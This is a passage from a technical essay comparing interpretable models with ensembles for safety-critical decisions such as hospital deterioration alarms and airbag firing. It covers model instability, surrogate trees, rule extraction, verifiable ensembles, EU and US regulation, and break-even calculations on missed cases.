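The nurse also needs information that the ensemble's members lacked. If two patients have the same readings and only one will deteriorate, the nurse cannot tell which one from the readings, but might be able to by examining the patients. The studies by Black, Cooper and their colleagues measured what happened to the cases the ensembles answered, but not whether people did better on the rest.

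A close vote inside one forest is also different from a close result in the refit test. If each tree trained on a random subsample has a 55% chance of voting for the alarm, a forest of 500 trees will have a majority for the alarm about 99% of the time. Another forest grown from the same records would almost certainly give the same answer, even though its trees are nearly evenly split. But new records could move the 55% below half. To find out how much the forest's answer depends on its training records, the hospital has to resample them and retrain the whole forest, as Cooper and colleagues did.

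### When every member is wrong

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a useful warning only if some of them classify the dangerous case correctly. Members trained on subsamples of the same records can all learn the same mistake. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals gave them intensive care. Almost any random half of those records would show the same pattern, so nearly all the trees in a forest could learn that asthma lowers the risk of death.

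Trees also tend to agree about patients unlike any in the training data. If no training patient had a pulse above 160, no tree can have a cut-off above 160, so each tree treats a pulse of 220 exactly as it treats one of 160. The vote may be unanimous even though no tree was trained on such a patient.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ensemble members fail together. It tested four ensembles on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each ensemble combined three different language models, rather than copies of one model trained on different subsamples. All three models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions when given only the question, and on 6.5% when also given passages retrieved from a radiology reference site.

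The models' errors coincided much more often than independent errors would. The 34 models in the study were wrong on an average of 26.5% of questions without outside material. If three models with that error rate erred independently, they would all be wrong on about 1.9% of questions, and would pick the same wrong option even less often. The four ensembles' majority answers were wrong on 17% of questions on average, and about a third of those errors were unanimous. A rule that sent only split votes to a radiologist would have missed all the unanimous errors.

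The failures were concentrated in a few hard questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could have led to serious harm. On one of them, all 34 were wrong. Better information helped far more than voting did. Giving the models a short explanation written by a clinician reduced the rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this reduction is an upper limit on what better information could achieve. The results may not carry over directly to a ward alarm, but ensemble members trained on overlapping samples of one hospital's records probably have more in common than language models from different developers.

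Designers can try to make an ensemble's members differ more. *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) trains models on different subsets of the variables, keeps those that perform about equally well, and combines ones that rely on different variables. If one variable becomes unreliable, perhaps because a sensor has been replaced, members that do not use it can still be right, and their disagreement with the others serves as a warning. This approach does not help with a danger that none of the variables record, or with a misleading pattern that many of them reflect.

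### Making a single model more stable

People who prefer a single interpretable model can still reduce some of these losses. To keep a model from changing too much at each update, Côté and Côté started the new model from the old one's predictions and had it learn only the corrections. This cut the movement of the EBM's curves by about half in eight of nine tests, usually with less than a 1% change in their measure of predictive error. Their simulated updates did not use the dates of the records, so a real change over time would be a harder test.

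Anchoring a model in this way spares staff from relearning it at every update, but the original choice is just as arbitrary. If the first model was one of the 45 refits that did not flag a patient, an anchored update will probably not flag that patient either.

A designer can also build one tree to represent a whole forest. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) reports that trees built this way used almost the same variables each time, while ordinary trees varied much more. This gave doctors a more consistent explanation, but in one comparison the predictions for patients were no more stable than those of ordinary trees.

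The optimal decision tree for one sample may not be the best for the next, especially when many trees score almost equally well. This is so even though *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) describes optimal trees as clearly outperforming greedy ones. On a set of home-loan records, Edelhertz and colleagues listed 5,497 small trees with nearly the best achievable score. Many of these trees made the same predictions as others, but together they still gave 347 different sets of predictions on the test data.

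### Letting experts choose among good models

The hospital could show doctors this Rashomon set of near-optimal trees instead of letting the program choose from it. Doctors could reject trees that treat asthma as protective, or prefer a tree that starts with a reading nurses take reliably. They would not want to compare 347 trees by hand, so the designers would first have to filter the trees by such rules. Listing every near-optimal tree is practical only when there are few variables. Edelhertz and colleagues could not do it for their cause-of-death interviews, which had too many.

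This replaces an accidental choice with one that the hospital can explain and defend. Cooper and colleagues object that choosing from a set of good models only moves the arbitrariness to the selection step. That is true for patients on whom the models still disagree after the doctors have ruled out every model they have a medical reason to reject. The objection is less convincing where the doctors know something that the data do not show, as they did about asthma.

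The hospital could also let the near-optimal trees vote, though this, like subagging, gives up the single readable rule. On the home-loan data, leaving out some of the training records changed 4.1% of a single tree's predictions on average. A vote among representatives of the near-optimal trees cut this to 0.5%, as did subagging. On an artificial data set designed to have many conflicting good trees, instability fell from 27.5% to 8.0% with the near-optimal trees and to 3.3% with subagging. Edelhertz and colleagues concluded that near-optimal trees are not yet a general substitute for subsampling.

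### Using an ensemble only to mark doubtful cases

A hospital can use its readable model to raise alarms and use refits in the background to find out where that model is unreliable. Riley and Collins (2023) propose a classification instability index for this in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. The index is the share of refits that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the deployed model. If the deployed model raises an alarm and 45 of 100 refits do not, the index is 45%. Staff would still see one rule and one reason, with a note that the decision is unstable.

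In the heart-attack study, Riley and colleagues calculated this index for a threshold of 10% risk. With the full data, it was low except for patients whose estimated risk was very close to 10%. A hospital using that model could skip the refits and simply review patients near the threshold. With only 500 training patients, some people with an estimated risk of 20% still had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. Distance from the threshold would then have been a poor guide to which decisions to trust, and the hospital would have needed the refits or more training data.

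The index cannot reveal a mistake that every refit makes, because all the refits are trained on the same records. A patient with asthma could have an index of zero and still be wrongly sent home.

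## Ways to keep part of both

Refitting a readable model can show staff that a decision is unstable, but it does not make the model more accurate. A hospital that also wants some of an ensemble's accuracy can train a readable model to imitate the ensemble, extract a short set of rules from the ensemble, or build the ensemble from models small enough to check. It can also use a readable model for most cases and the ensemble for the rest.

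### Training a readable model on a forest's answers

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate the predictions of a more complex one. A hospital could make one by training a forest on its records and replacing each patient's recorded outcome with the forest's prediction. It would then train, say, a short tree on the relabelled records and check how often the tree and the forest agree on new patients. Engineers have turned a power-grid controller into a tree in much the same way.

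A tree trained on the relabelled records can be better than one trained on the real outcomes. Suppose 100 training patients have nearly the same readings and 30 of them deteriorated, largely by chance. A tree trained on the outcomes may split this group on a chance pattern in the data. The forest averages over many samples and will probably label nearly all 100 safe, so a tree trained on its labels is less likely to split them. The forest can also label patients whose outcomes nobody recorded, which gives the tree more training cases.

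However, a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while using different variables. Suppose a forest trained on pneumonia records has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. If 6% of patients have asthma and the forest classifies a third of them as low-risk for this reason alone, a short tree that does not use asthma could still match the forest's predictions for 98% of patients. A reviewer who read only the tree would wrongly conclude that the forest had not learned the asthma rule.

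Correlated readings cause the same problem. If pulse and breathing rate usually rise together, a surrogate that uses breathing rate can match the predictions of a forest that relies on pulse. The two will disagree on a patient who takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, but the test data may include too few such patients for anyone to notice.

### A comparison of twelve methods

In *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity. They applied 12 methods to forests of 500 trees in 11 simulations and on 67 real data sets, 39 of which were classification tasks. For each readable model, they recorded how often it agreed with the forest, whether it used the same variables, how large it was, and how well it predicted the real outcomes. They tested only six of the methods on the classification tasks, because the available software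 for the others could not handle most of those tasks.

| Method | How it makes a readable model | Results for classification |
|---|---|---|
| inTrees | Picks rules from the forest's own trees and puts them in a list | Best average rank on real data, both for agreement with the forest and for F1 |
| CTree | Grows a tree on the forest's predictions, choosing questions by statistical tests | Second for agreement; best F1 in two of three simulations |
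| OC-CART | Grows an ordinary greedy tree on the forest's predictions | Third for agreement, and best on the 13 largest data sets |
| RuleFit | Fits a weighted sum of rules and variables to the forest's predictions | Second for F1, but failed completely on two data sets |
| ART | Builds a new tree that uses variables much as the forest does | Smallest models, with two to five decisions in the simulations |
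| MRT | Picks the tree in the forest that most resembles the others | Closest to the forest's use of variables, but with 25 to 76 decisions in the simulations |

No method was best on every aim. inTrees, the strongest overall for classification, turns each path in the forest into a candidate rule and drops conditions that add nothing. It then puts the rule with the lowest error first, removes the cases it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. It measures error against real outcomes, so the resulting list of rules need not agree with the forest.

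In one simulation, each case had 20 yes-or-no variables, and the class depended on whether exactly one of the first two was "yes". RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different variables. ART and inTrees used both relevant variables and none of the 18 irrelevant ones. MRT used both relevant variables and most of the irrelevant ones.

Whether MRT's extra variables are a fault depends on the purpose. If the forest uses irrelevant variables, an accurate description of the forest should include them. But a hospital that wants to learn what endangers its patients, or to use the readable model to raise alarms, would rather leave them out.

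The study gives only limited guidance on how much is lost when a single model replaces the forest, because its main results are ranks, which don't show how far apart the methods are. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not tune the methods to each data set, and they set the forest's minimum node size to 10% of the training cases. Designers usually let a forest's trees grow much deeper, and a deeper forest may be harder to imitate. The measure of structure is also coarse, because it compares only which variables the models use, not their cut-offs. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods matched the forest perfectly on this measure just by using both.

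### Explaining the forest or replacing it

A hospital can use the surrogate either to explain the forest's alarms or to replace the forest as the alarm, and these uses require different tests.

If the forest stays in use, the surrogate tree's agreement with it matters most. Suppose the two disagree on 4% of patients. For those patients, the tree gives reasons for the opposite decision, so the software should show staff no explanation. For the other 96%, the tree's reasons may still differ from the forest's. A proof that the tree always raises an alarm when oxygen saturation is below 85% doesn't apply to the forest, and correcting the tree doesn't change the forest.

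If the surrogate replaces the forest, its reasons are the real reasons for every decision, and any proof or repair applies to the alarm itself. Agreement with the forest no longer matters, but accuracy on real outcomes does. Let *e* be the forest's error rate, *d* the share of patients on whom the two models disagree, and *b* the share on whom they disagree and the forest is wrong. For a yes-or-no alarm, the surrogate is right in the cases counted by *b*, so

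surrogate's error rate = *e* + *d* − 2*b*

With *e* = 10% and *d* = 4%, the surrogate's error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The hospital therefore has to test the surrogate on real outcomes and compare it with readable models trained without a forest, such as an optimal tree or an EBM, to see whether using the forest helped.

### Extracting a few rules

Designers can also keep only some of the ensemble's rules. Liu and colleagues tried this on a survey of 4,000 people, with an ensemble of 500 boosted trees that predicted household income. The ensemble's 32,000 rules explained 55% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. Ten extracted rules explained 50%, and a single tree with four leaves explained 28%. The ten rules kept about four-fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree, although a tree that small is easy to beat.

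Their method treats every node of every tree as a candidate rule, made up of the conditions on the way to that node. It selects some of the nodes and gives each a weight *w*ᵢ. A person's predicted income *ŷ*ₖ is then the weighted sum of the average incomes in the selected nodes that the person falls into. The program chooses nodes and weights to minimise

½ Σ(*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ)² + (1/2γ) Σ*w*ᵢ²

where *y*ₖ is the real income and γ controls how strongly the second term discourages large weights. A budget limits the number of rules or, if the designers prefer, the total number of conditions. Because the program may stop at a node near the top of a tree, it can cut a rule with six conditions down to one or two. Earlier methods such as RuleFit kept or dropped each rule whole.

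Designers can choose a budget by running the program with many different budgets and plotting accuracy against the number of rules. On a set of wind records, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

SIRUS, one of the methods compared by Mairhöfer and colleagues, keeps the rules that appear in the largest share of a forest's trees. Ordinary trees rarely produce exactly the same rule twice because their cut-offs differ slightly, so SIRUS grows a forest that can split only at a few preset values of each variable. By default, it keeps ten rules with at most two conditions each. The comparison tested it only on numerical predictions, where it used variables much as the forest did.

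Extracted rules overlap, so a patient may match four of the ten, and the explanation then adds up four contributions. Liu and colleagues present their rules as a scorecard for this reason. Both methods also favour common patterns, which is a more serious problem for an alarm. Suppose a rule identifies ten of the 340 dangerous cases among 10,000 bed movements. Dropping the rule barely changes the total squared error, and few of SIRUS's trees may contain it, so a tight limit on the number of rules would probably exclude it. Designers should list the dangerous cases that the ensemble detects and the extracted rules miss, and have a doctor look for a pattern among them.

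They should also check that someone still maintains the software. The main package archive for the R programming language removed both inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 because of unresolved faults.

### One tree that reproduces a whole forest

Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed in 2020 how to replace a forest with a single tree without losing accuracy. Their program finds what they call a born-again tree, the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input.

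The program first collects every cut-off that the forest uses. A forest's answer cannot change between two neighbouring cut-offs, so the cut-offs divide all possible patients into a grid of cells with one answer each. The program then works up from single cells to larger blocks. A block with the same answer throughout needs one leaf. Any other block needs a split, and the program tries each cut-off inside it:

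leaves(block) = smallest value, over all cut-offs, of leaves(one side) + leaves(other side)

The result for the block that contains the whole grid gives the size of the smallest tree.

For example, suppose a forest has three trees that each check for one sign (fast breathing, a fast pulse or a high temperature), and it raises an alarm when at least two signs are present. The born-again tree checks breathing and then pulse. If both are fast or neither is, the majority is already settled; otherwise, the tree also checks temperature. This tree has six leaves and is easy to read.

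A born-again tree grows quickly as the forest gets larger. A majority vote on 11 separate signs needs 924 leaves, and one on 21 signs needs 705,432. The search also becomes slow, because five variables with ten cut-offs each give 1.25 billion blocks. A computer can still check safety rules on a large born-again tree, but a person gains little from it.

Vidal and Schiffer also tried removing splits that had no training cases on one side, which made the trees much smaller. The smaller trees match the forest on the training data but may differ from it on inputs unlike any in that data, which for some alarms are the inputs that worry engineers most.

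### An airbag controller that experts could check

Engineers at Siemens used machine learning to decide whether a car should fire its airbag. Nusser, Otte and colleagues explain in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* that an airbag can fire only once, so nothing can correct a wrong decision. In a frontal crash, the system has to fire it within 15 to 30 milliseconds. The engineers therefore wanted a guarantee that the model would behave correctly for every possible combination of sensor readings, including those that no crash test had produced.

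Test data could not give that guarantee. Sebastian Nusser, Clemens Otte and Werner Hauptmann reported in Mikut and Reischl's *Proceedings 17. Workshop Computational Intelligence* (2007) that they had about 40,000 data points with 30 variables each, but from only 40 crash tests. If each variable could take just ten values, there would be 10³⁰ combinations, nearly all of them untested. The engineers used a small example to show that a support vector machine, here a classifier with a curved boundary, could separate the available data well but change its output arbitrarily where there were no data. A person can see such a region on a plot of two variables, but data with 30 variables cannot be plotted this way.

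Their solution was to let each member of the ensemble use only two variables, or at most three. The version that worked best on the airbag data follows these steps:

1. Train models on different pairs of variables (30 variables give 435 pairs), with a heavy penalty for firing when the airbag should stay shut.
2. Keep the model that catches the most firing cases without a single wrong firing.
3. Set aside the cases that this model catches, and repeat the search on the rest.
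4. Fire the airbag if any of the kept models says "fire".

Experts then examined a plot of each model. Nusser (2009), in *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, says that when a plot showed unwanted behaviour, the designers could change the model's settings or choose a different pair of variables.

The engineers first arranged ten two-variable models in a tree, where each model's answer determined which model came next. The tree never fired the airbag wrongly, but it missed some crashes that needed it, all of one type. The engineers then used their own knowledge to divide the crashes into two types and built two models for each. These four models detected every crash that needed the airbag, again with no wrong firings, and the experts found all four boundaries reasonable. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008) report in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*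 that the method was successfully deployed in automotive safety electronics.

### Why separate checks were enough

Checking the members of an ordinary forest one at a time proves little, because the decision depends on how their votes combine. The airbag ensemble fires whenever any one member does, so its members can be checked separately. If experts confirm for each plot that the airbag should fire everywhere in the marked region, whatever the other 28 readings are, the ensemble can never fire wrongly. In the terms used earlier, every firing has a sufficient reason made up of two readings.

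The guarantee covers only one of the two possible errors, the airbag firing when it shouldn't. To prove that it always fires when it should, the experts would have to show that every dangerous combination of 30 readings falls inside at least one marked region, and no single plot can show that.

A hospital might prefer the opposite guarantee, that the alarm always sounds for a patient in danger. Each member could instead mark a region of safe patients, and the alarm would stay silent if the patient falls in any of these regions. But two readings are rarely enough to rule out danger. A patient with a normal pulse and normal breathing may still have dangerously low blood pressure.

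Nusser and colleagues ran into this problem in an artificial example with three variables. The 100 cases of one class were normal on all three, and the 150 cases of the other class were each abnormal on one. Two plots were enough to catch 146 of the 150 abnormal cases with no false alarms. With the roles reversed, no set of two-variable models worked, because in every plot one of the abnormal groups looked normal. They therefore used a small neural network to combine two of the variables into a new one. A single plot of the new variable against the third was then enough to clear 96 of the 100 normal cases without clearing any abnormal ones. The experts also had to check a second plot, which showed how the new variable depended on the original two.

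### What the restriction cost

Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann did not test an unrestricted model on the crash data, so how much accuracy they gave up there is unknown. They measured this loss on standard data sets with three or more classes in a paper in Okun and Valentini's *Workshop on Supervised and Unsupervised Ensemble Methods and their Applications* (2008). For each data set, they ranked the classes by how serious it would be to misclassify them. They then counted all errors and, separately, the serious ones, in which a model mistook a class for a lower-ranked one. Sending a patient who needs intensive care to a general ward after surgery would be a serious error.

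The table compares an ensemble of two-variable models with one support vector machine that used all the variables.

| Data set | Variables | All errors, two-variable models | All errors, full model | Serious errors, two-variable models | Serious errors, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 6.4% | 3.0% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Wines | 13 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Skin diseases | 33 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 0.23% | 0.17% |
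| Image regions | 18 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.58% |
| Patients after surgery | 7 | 25.1% | 23.2% | 0.27% | 0.34% |

The restriction added between 1.9 and 6.5 percentage points of error but hardly changed the rate of serious errors, because of how the ensemble assigns classes. It starts with the class that is least harmful to get wrong and assigns a case to it only when a member recognises the case. It then does the same for the next class, and any case that no member recognises goes to the class that is most harmful to get wrong. Most of its mistakes are therefore on the cautious side.

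The percentages are probably too low, because nine-tenths of the cases used to measure the errors were also used for training. This overlap may inflate the full model's accuracy more, since that model is more flexible. If so, the restriction reduces accuracy by less than the table shows.

### Ensembles of a few small models

A small ensemble can provide most of the variance reduction available from averaging. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, *B* members remove a share 1 − 1/*B* of the variance that an unlimited number would remove. Three members remove 67% of it, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%, whatever the correlation between members. A hospital could therefore use three short trees, few enough for a computer to check completely, and get two-thirds of the possible reduction for trees of that kind.

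Small members have a larger bias, and averaging removes bias only if the members miss different things. In 2020, Anthony Christidis and colleagues proposed split regularized regression to achieve this for linear models. It trains a few models together, with one penalty that keeps each model short and another that discourages two models from using the same variable. On a hospital ward, one model might use breathing and oxygen, another pulse and blood pressure, and a third the blood tests.

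The average of several linear scores is also a linear score, so staff can read the result as three short scores or one long one. The method fails when two variables are informative only in combination, because no linear model can represent that, however the variables are divided. Short trees can represent it, but only if one tree contains both variables.

### Passing hard cases to the ensemble

The last option is to leave both models as they are and divide the patients between them. Vincent Pisztora and Jia Li developed a method for this in 2023. Designers choose what share of cases should get an explainable decision, and the method learns which cases to give to the readable model so that the combination is as accurate as possible. On tabular data sets, the readable model decided 74% of cases on average while the combination stayed accurate. Sometimes the combination was more accurate than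 either model alone.

For example, the two models disagreed on 18 of the 200 dangerous cases in the earlier test set. The ensemble was right on 12 of those and the single model on six. A perfect division would send only those 12 to the ensemble and the rest to the single model. It would detect 168 cases, or 84%, compared with 81% for the ensemble alone and 78% for the single model alone.

The hospital doesn't know in advance which patients those 12 are, so it has to predict them from the readings. It can run both models on validation patients, mark the ones on whom only the ensemble is right, and train a third model, the router, to recognise similar patients. With so few examples, the router will make many mistakes. A simpler rule sends the ensemble every patient whose score from the readable model is close to the threshold. That rule fails when the readable model is confidently wrong, as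 it would be about a patient with asthma.

The router should be readable too. If it is a short tree, the hospital knows which patients the readable model will always classify, and can prove that safety rules hold for them. For example, the router could send every patient with an oxygen saturation below 85% to a tree that always raises the alarm in that range. If the router is another forest, the hospital can't tell in advance which patients' classifications will come with a reason.

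An average of 74% also doesn't show which patients' cases get explained. The New York forest raised 2,287 alarms per 10,000 bed movements. If a ward gave 74% of movements to a readable model, the ensemble would decide the other 2,600, which could include every alarm. The readable model would then explain only why patients with normal readings had not set off an alarm, which staff seldom ask. Doctors are also most likely to disagree with an alarm and want to know the reasons for it in the hard cases. A hospital should therefore measure the share of decisions explained separately for alarms and for patients who later deteriorated.

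On the other hand, a readable model is least reliable on the hard cases, and a clear reason for a wrong decision may do more harm than no reason. When a patient is near the threshold, a more accurate alarm and a prompt to examine the patient might help a nurse more than an explanation would. This argument is weaker for reviewers, who look for faults that affect many patients. They can read the rule for the easy cases, but they won't find faults in how the ensemble handles the rest unless they test for them.

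A hospital that wants a reason for every alarm can reverse the arrangement. The ensemble first screens out the patients it classifies as safe, and the readable model then classifies the rest. An alarm sounds only when both models flag a patient. Both models flagged 150 of the 200 dangerous cases in the test set, so the detection rate would fall to 75%. There would also be fewer false alarms, so the designers could lower both thresholds, accepting some additional false alarms to recover part of the lost detection.

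## Calculating whether the extra accuracy is worth its cost

A hospital choosing between an ensemble and a readable model should first check whether a law, a standard or a practical limit already settles the choice. For example, if nurses must be able to work out the score during a computer failure, the hospital needs a points chart, however accurate the ensemble is. Legal rules are usually less decisive. The main EU and US rules do not ban ensembles, but many require reasons, human oversight or testing, which can be harder to provide for an ensemble.

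### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices are still covered. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for credit, infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. An alarm already in use on its starting date stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

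Two of the requirements directly affect the choice of model. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions stating its accuracy and known risks. *Article 14* requires the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system, and to stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Neither article names a type of model, but Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that a forest with a separate explanation tool could qualify.

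artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* shows the same approach, since lawmakers responded there to concerns about opaque and complex systems by requiring transparency, not simplicity. It is still unclear how much transparency is enough, because most of the technical standards that should define it are unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one had come out by then, and it concerned quality management.

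Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by a decision that rests on a high-risk system from Annex III also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how far anyone can use it before then. A refused borrower would have the right, but a ward patient generally would not, because Annex III does not list ward alarms. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right also excludes decisions based on safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of electricity, gas, water and heating.

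The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions made without human involvement, such as an automatic loan refusal. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, called the AI Act's version more explicit. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A lender can therefore use an ensemble if it can explain the refusals in plain terms, and a lender with a readable model would also have to provide more than a list of weights.

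US lenders have had a similar duty for decades under Regulation B, which PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* describes as the rulebook for processing credit applications. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, based on factors the lender really used, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns this duty. A lender with a forest can comply by working out the reasons from the forest itself rather than from a surrogate, which could give false reasons.

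US bank regulators replaced their general guidance on models in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. The regulators treat complexity as one source of risk and call for more rigorous testing to address it. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, they accept interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead. The guidance doesn't cover simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it might not apply to a points score that experts set by hand, but it probably would apply to one learned from data.

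In the US, software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth, under which doctors must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely mainly on the software. An interpretable model makes this review easier. Software can also help by showing relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, according to National Law Review.

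*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the criteria but is not binding. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier that did not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Making the model readable may not change a ward alarm's regulatory status, because time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The maker would then have to show that the alarm was safe and effective, which is possible with an ensemble.

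Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, carmakers' engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Higher-graded hazards require stricter development and testing. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in vehicles, adds that engineers should argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk from the AI's errors is acceptable. Neither document bans ensembles. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle laws.

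Evidence requirements can still rule out a particular ensemble. If an airbag maker needs proof that a model will never fire wrongly, and no solver can finish that proof for a 500-tree forest, the maker cannot use that forest. A hospital may set similar requirements for its alarm. If both models meet the requirements, the choice depends on their benefits and drawbacks.

### Thirty extra misses

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 cases a year, 1,000 of them dangerous. The designers have set both models to a 5% false-alarm rate, so each raises 4,950 false alarms among the 99,000 safe cases. In testing, the ensemble detects 900 of the dangerous cases and the single model detects 870.

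The single model therefore misses 30 more cases a year than the ensemble. To justify choosing it, the hospital needs a reason to expect that its readability will make up for those misses, or that the ensemble's other drawbacks outweigh them. Readability could help if reviewers find a fault they would have overlooked in the ensemble, or if staff act on more of the alarms.

### A fault that reviewers might find

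Suppose both models have learned a fault like the asthma rule, which would cause 200 extra misses a year that do not show up in testing. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of finding and repairing the fault if the hospital uses the single model. That model then avoids an average of 200Δ misses, and it breaks even when

200 × Δ = 30, so Δ = 0.15

The single model is the better choice if it raises the chance of finding the fault by more than 15 percentage points, for example from 40% to 56%.

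This calculation assumes that the fault exists. If the fault exists with probability *q* and would cause *H* extra misses, the break-even condition is *q* × Δ × *H* = 30. The table gives the required Δ, the increase in the chance of finding the fault, in percentage points.

| Extra misses a year | Fault certain | Fault 50% likely | Fault 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | Impossible | Impossible |
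| 100 | 30 | 60 | Impossible |
| 200 | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| 500 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

All three inputs are assumptions that the hospital should try to measure. It could estimate Δ by planting faults: engineers would alter some training records to create a known misleading pattern, train both kinds of model on them, and ask separate groups of reviewers to look for problems. The forest's reviewers should have the software they would use in practice, such as a solver or a program that changes one variable at a time. If they find 90% of the planted faults, Δ can be at most 10 points.

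The number of extra misses depends on how long the fault lasts. Without the fault, the ensemble would miss about 100 dangerous cases a year, or eight a month. The fault would raise this to 25 a month. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever it counts 16 or more misses in a month. This would happen in about 1% of months without the fault and about 98% with it. If engineers then corrected the fault within two months of its appearance, it would cause about 33 extra misses instead of 200. The single model would need to raise the chance of finding the fault beforehand by 90 percentage points to break even in that year.

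Good monitoring therefore removes much of the case for a readable model, provided that the fault causes misses that someone counts. Monitoring would not give early warning of a fault that affects patients only during a rare epidemic. It also detects a fault without identifying the cause, which engineers may take longer to find in a forest.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models can also lead to better accuracy. When Rudin and colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. They gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. In the hospital example, such improvements would have to add three percentage points of detection to make up for the 30 misses. However, engineers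 could also retrain the ensemble on the corrected data, and it might improve just as much. In that case, it would be worth building a readable model to study the data, but not necessarily using it as the alarm.

### Whether staff act on the alarm

A detection helps a patient only if someone responds to it. Suppose staff act on 70% of the ensemble's genuine alarms and 74% of the single model's, perhaps because they can see the reason for each one. The numbers of dangerous cases on which they act are

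ensemble: 900 × 0.70 = 630

single model: 870 × 0.74 ≈ 644

The less accurate model now does better. It would match the ensemble at a response rate of 630/870, or 72.4%, an improvement of about 2.4 points.

These response rates are also assumptions, and the evidence gives little reason to expect the improvement, since people in the apartment experiments followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one. Readability could even lower the response rate. A nurse who sees that an alarm is based mainly on breathing rate may remember that the patient had just climbed the stairs, and dismiss a genuine alarm. If staff acted on only 68% of the single model's genuine alarms, they would reach about 592 dangerous cases, 38 fewer than with the ensemble.

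Settling this would take a large trial. The hospital would need nearly 2,000 genuine alarms from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 74% from 70% at the usual level of significance. Together the models would produce fewer than 900 genuine alarms a year if each covered half the wards, so the trial would last more than four years. Ten hospitals of the same size could finish in about six months. They should count the alarms that led to an examination or treatment, since a nurse can silence an alarm without doing anything for the patient.

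### Net benefit

The comparison so far has been simple because both models raise the same number of false alarms. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, can also compare models that differ in both detections and false alarms. Its central formula is

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where TP is the number of genuine alarms, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of cases. The threshold probability *p* is the risk at which staff would be indifferent between having an alarm and not having one. If they would accept 19 false alarms to detect one dangerous case, *p* is 1/20, or 5%, and each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a detection.

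| | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 900 | 4,950 | 639 |
| Single model | 870 | 4,950 | 609 |
| Alarm for every patient | 1,000 | 99,000 | −4,211 |
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

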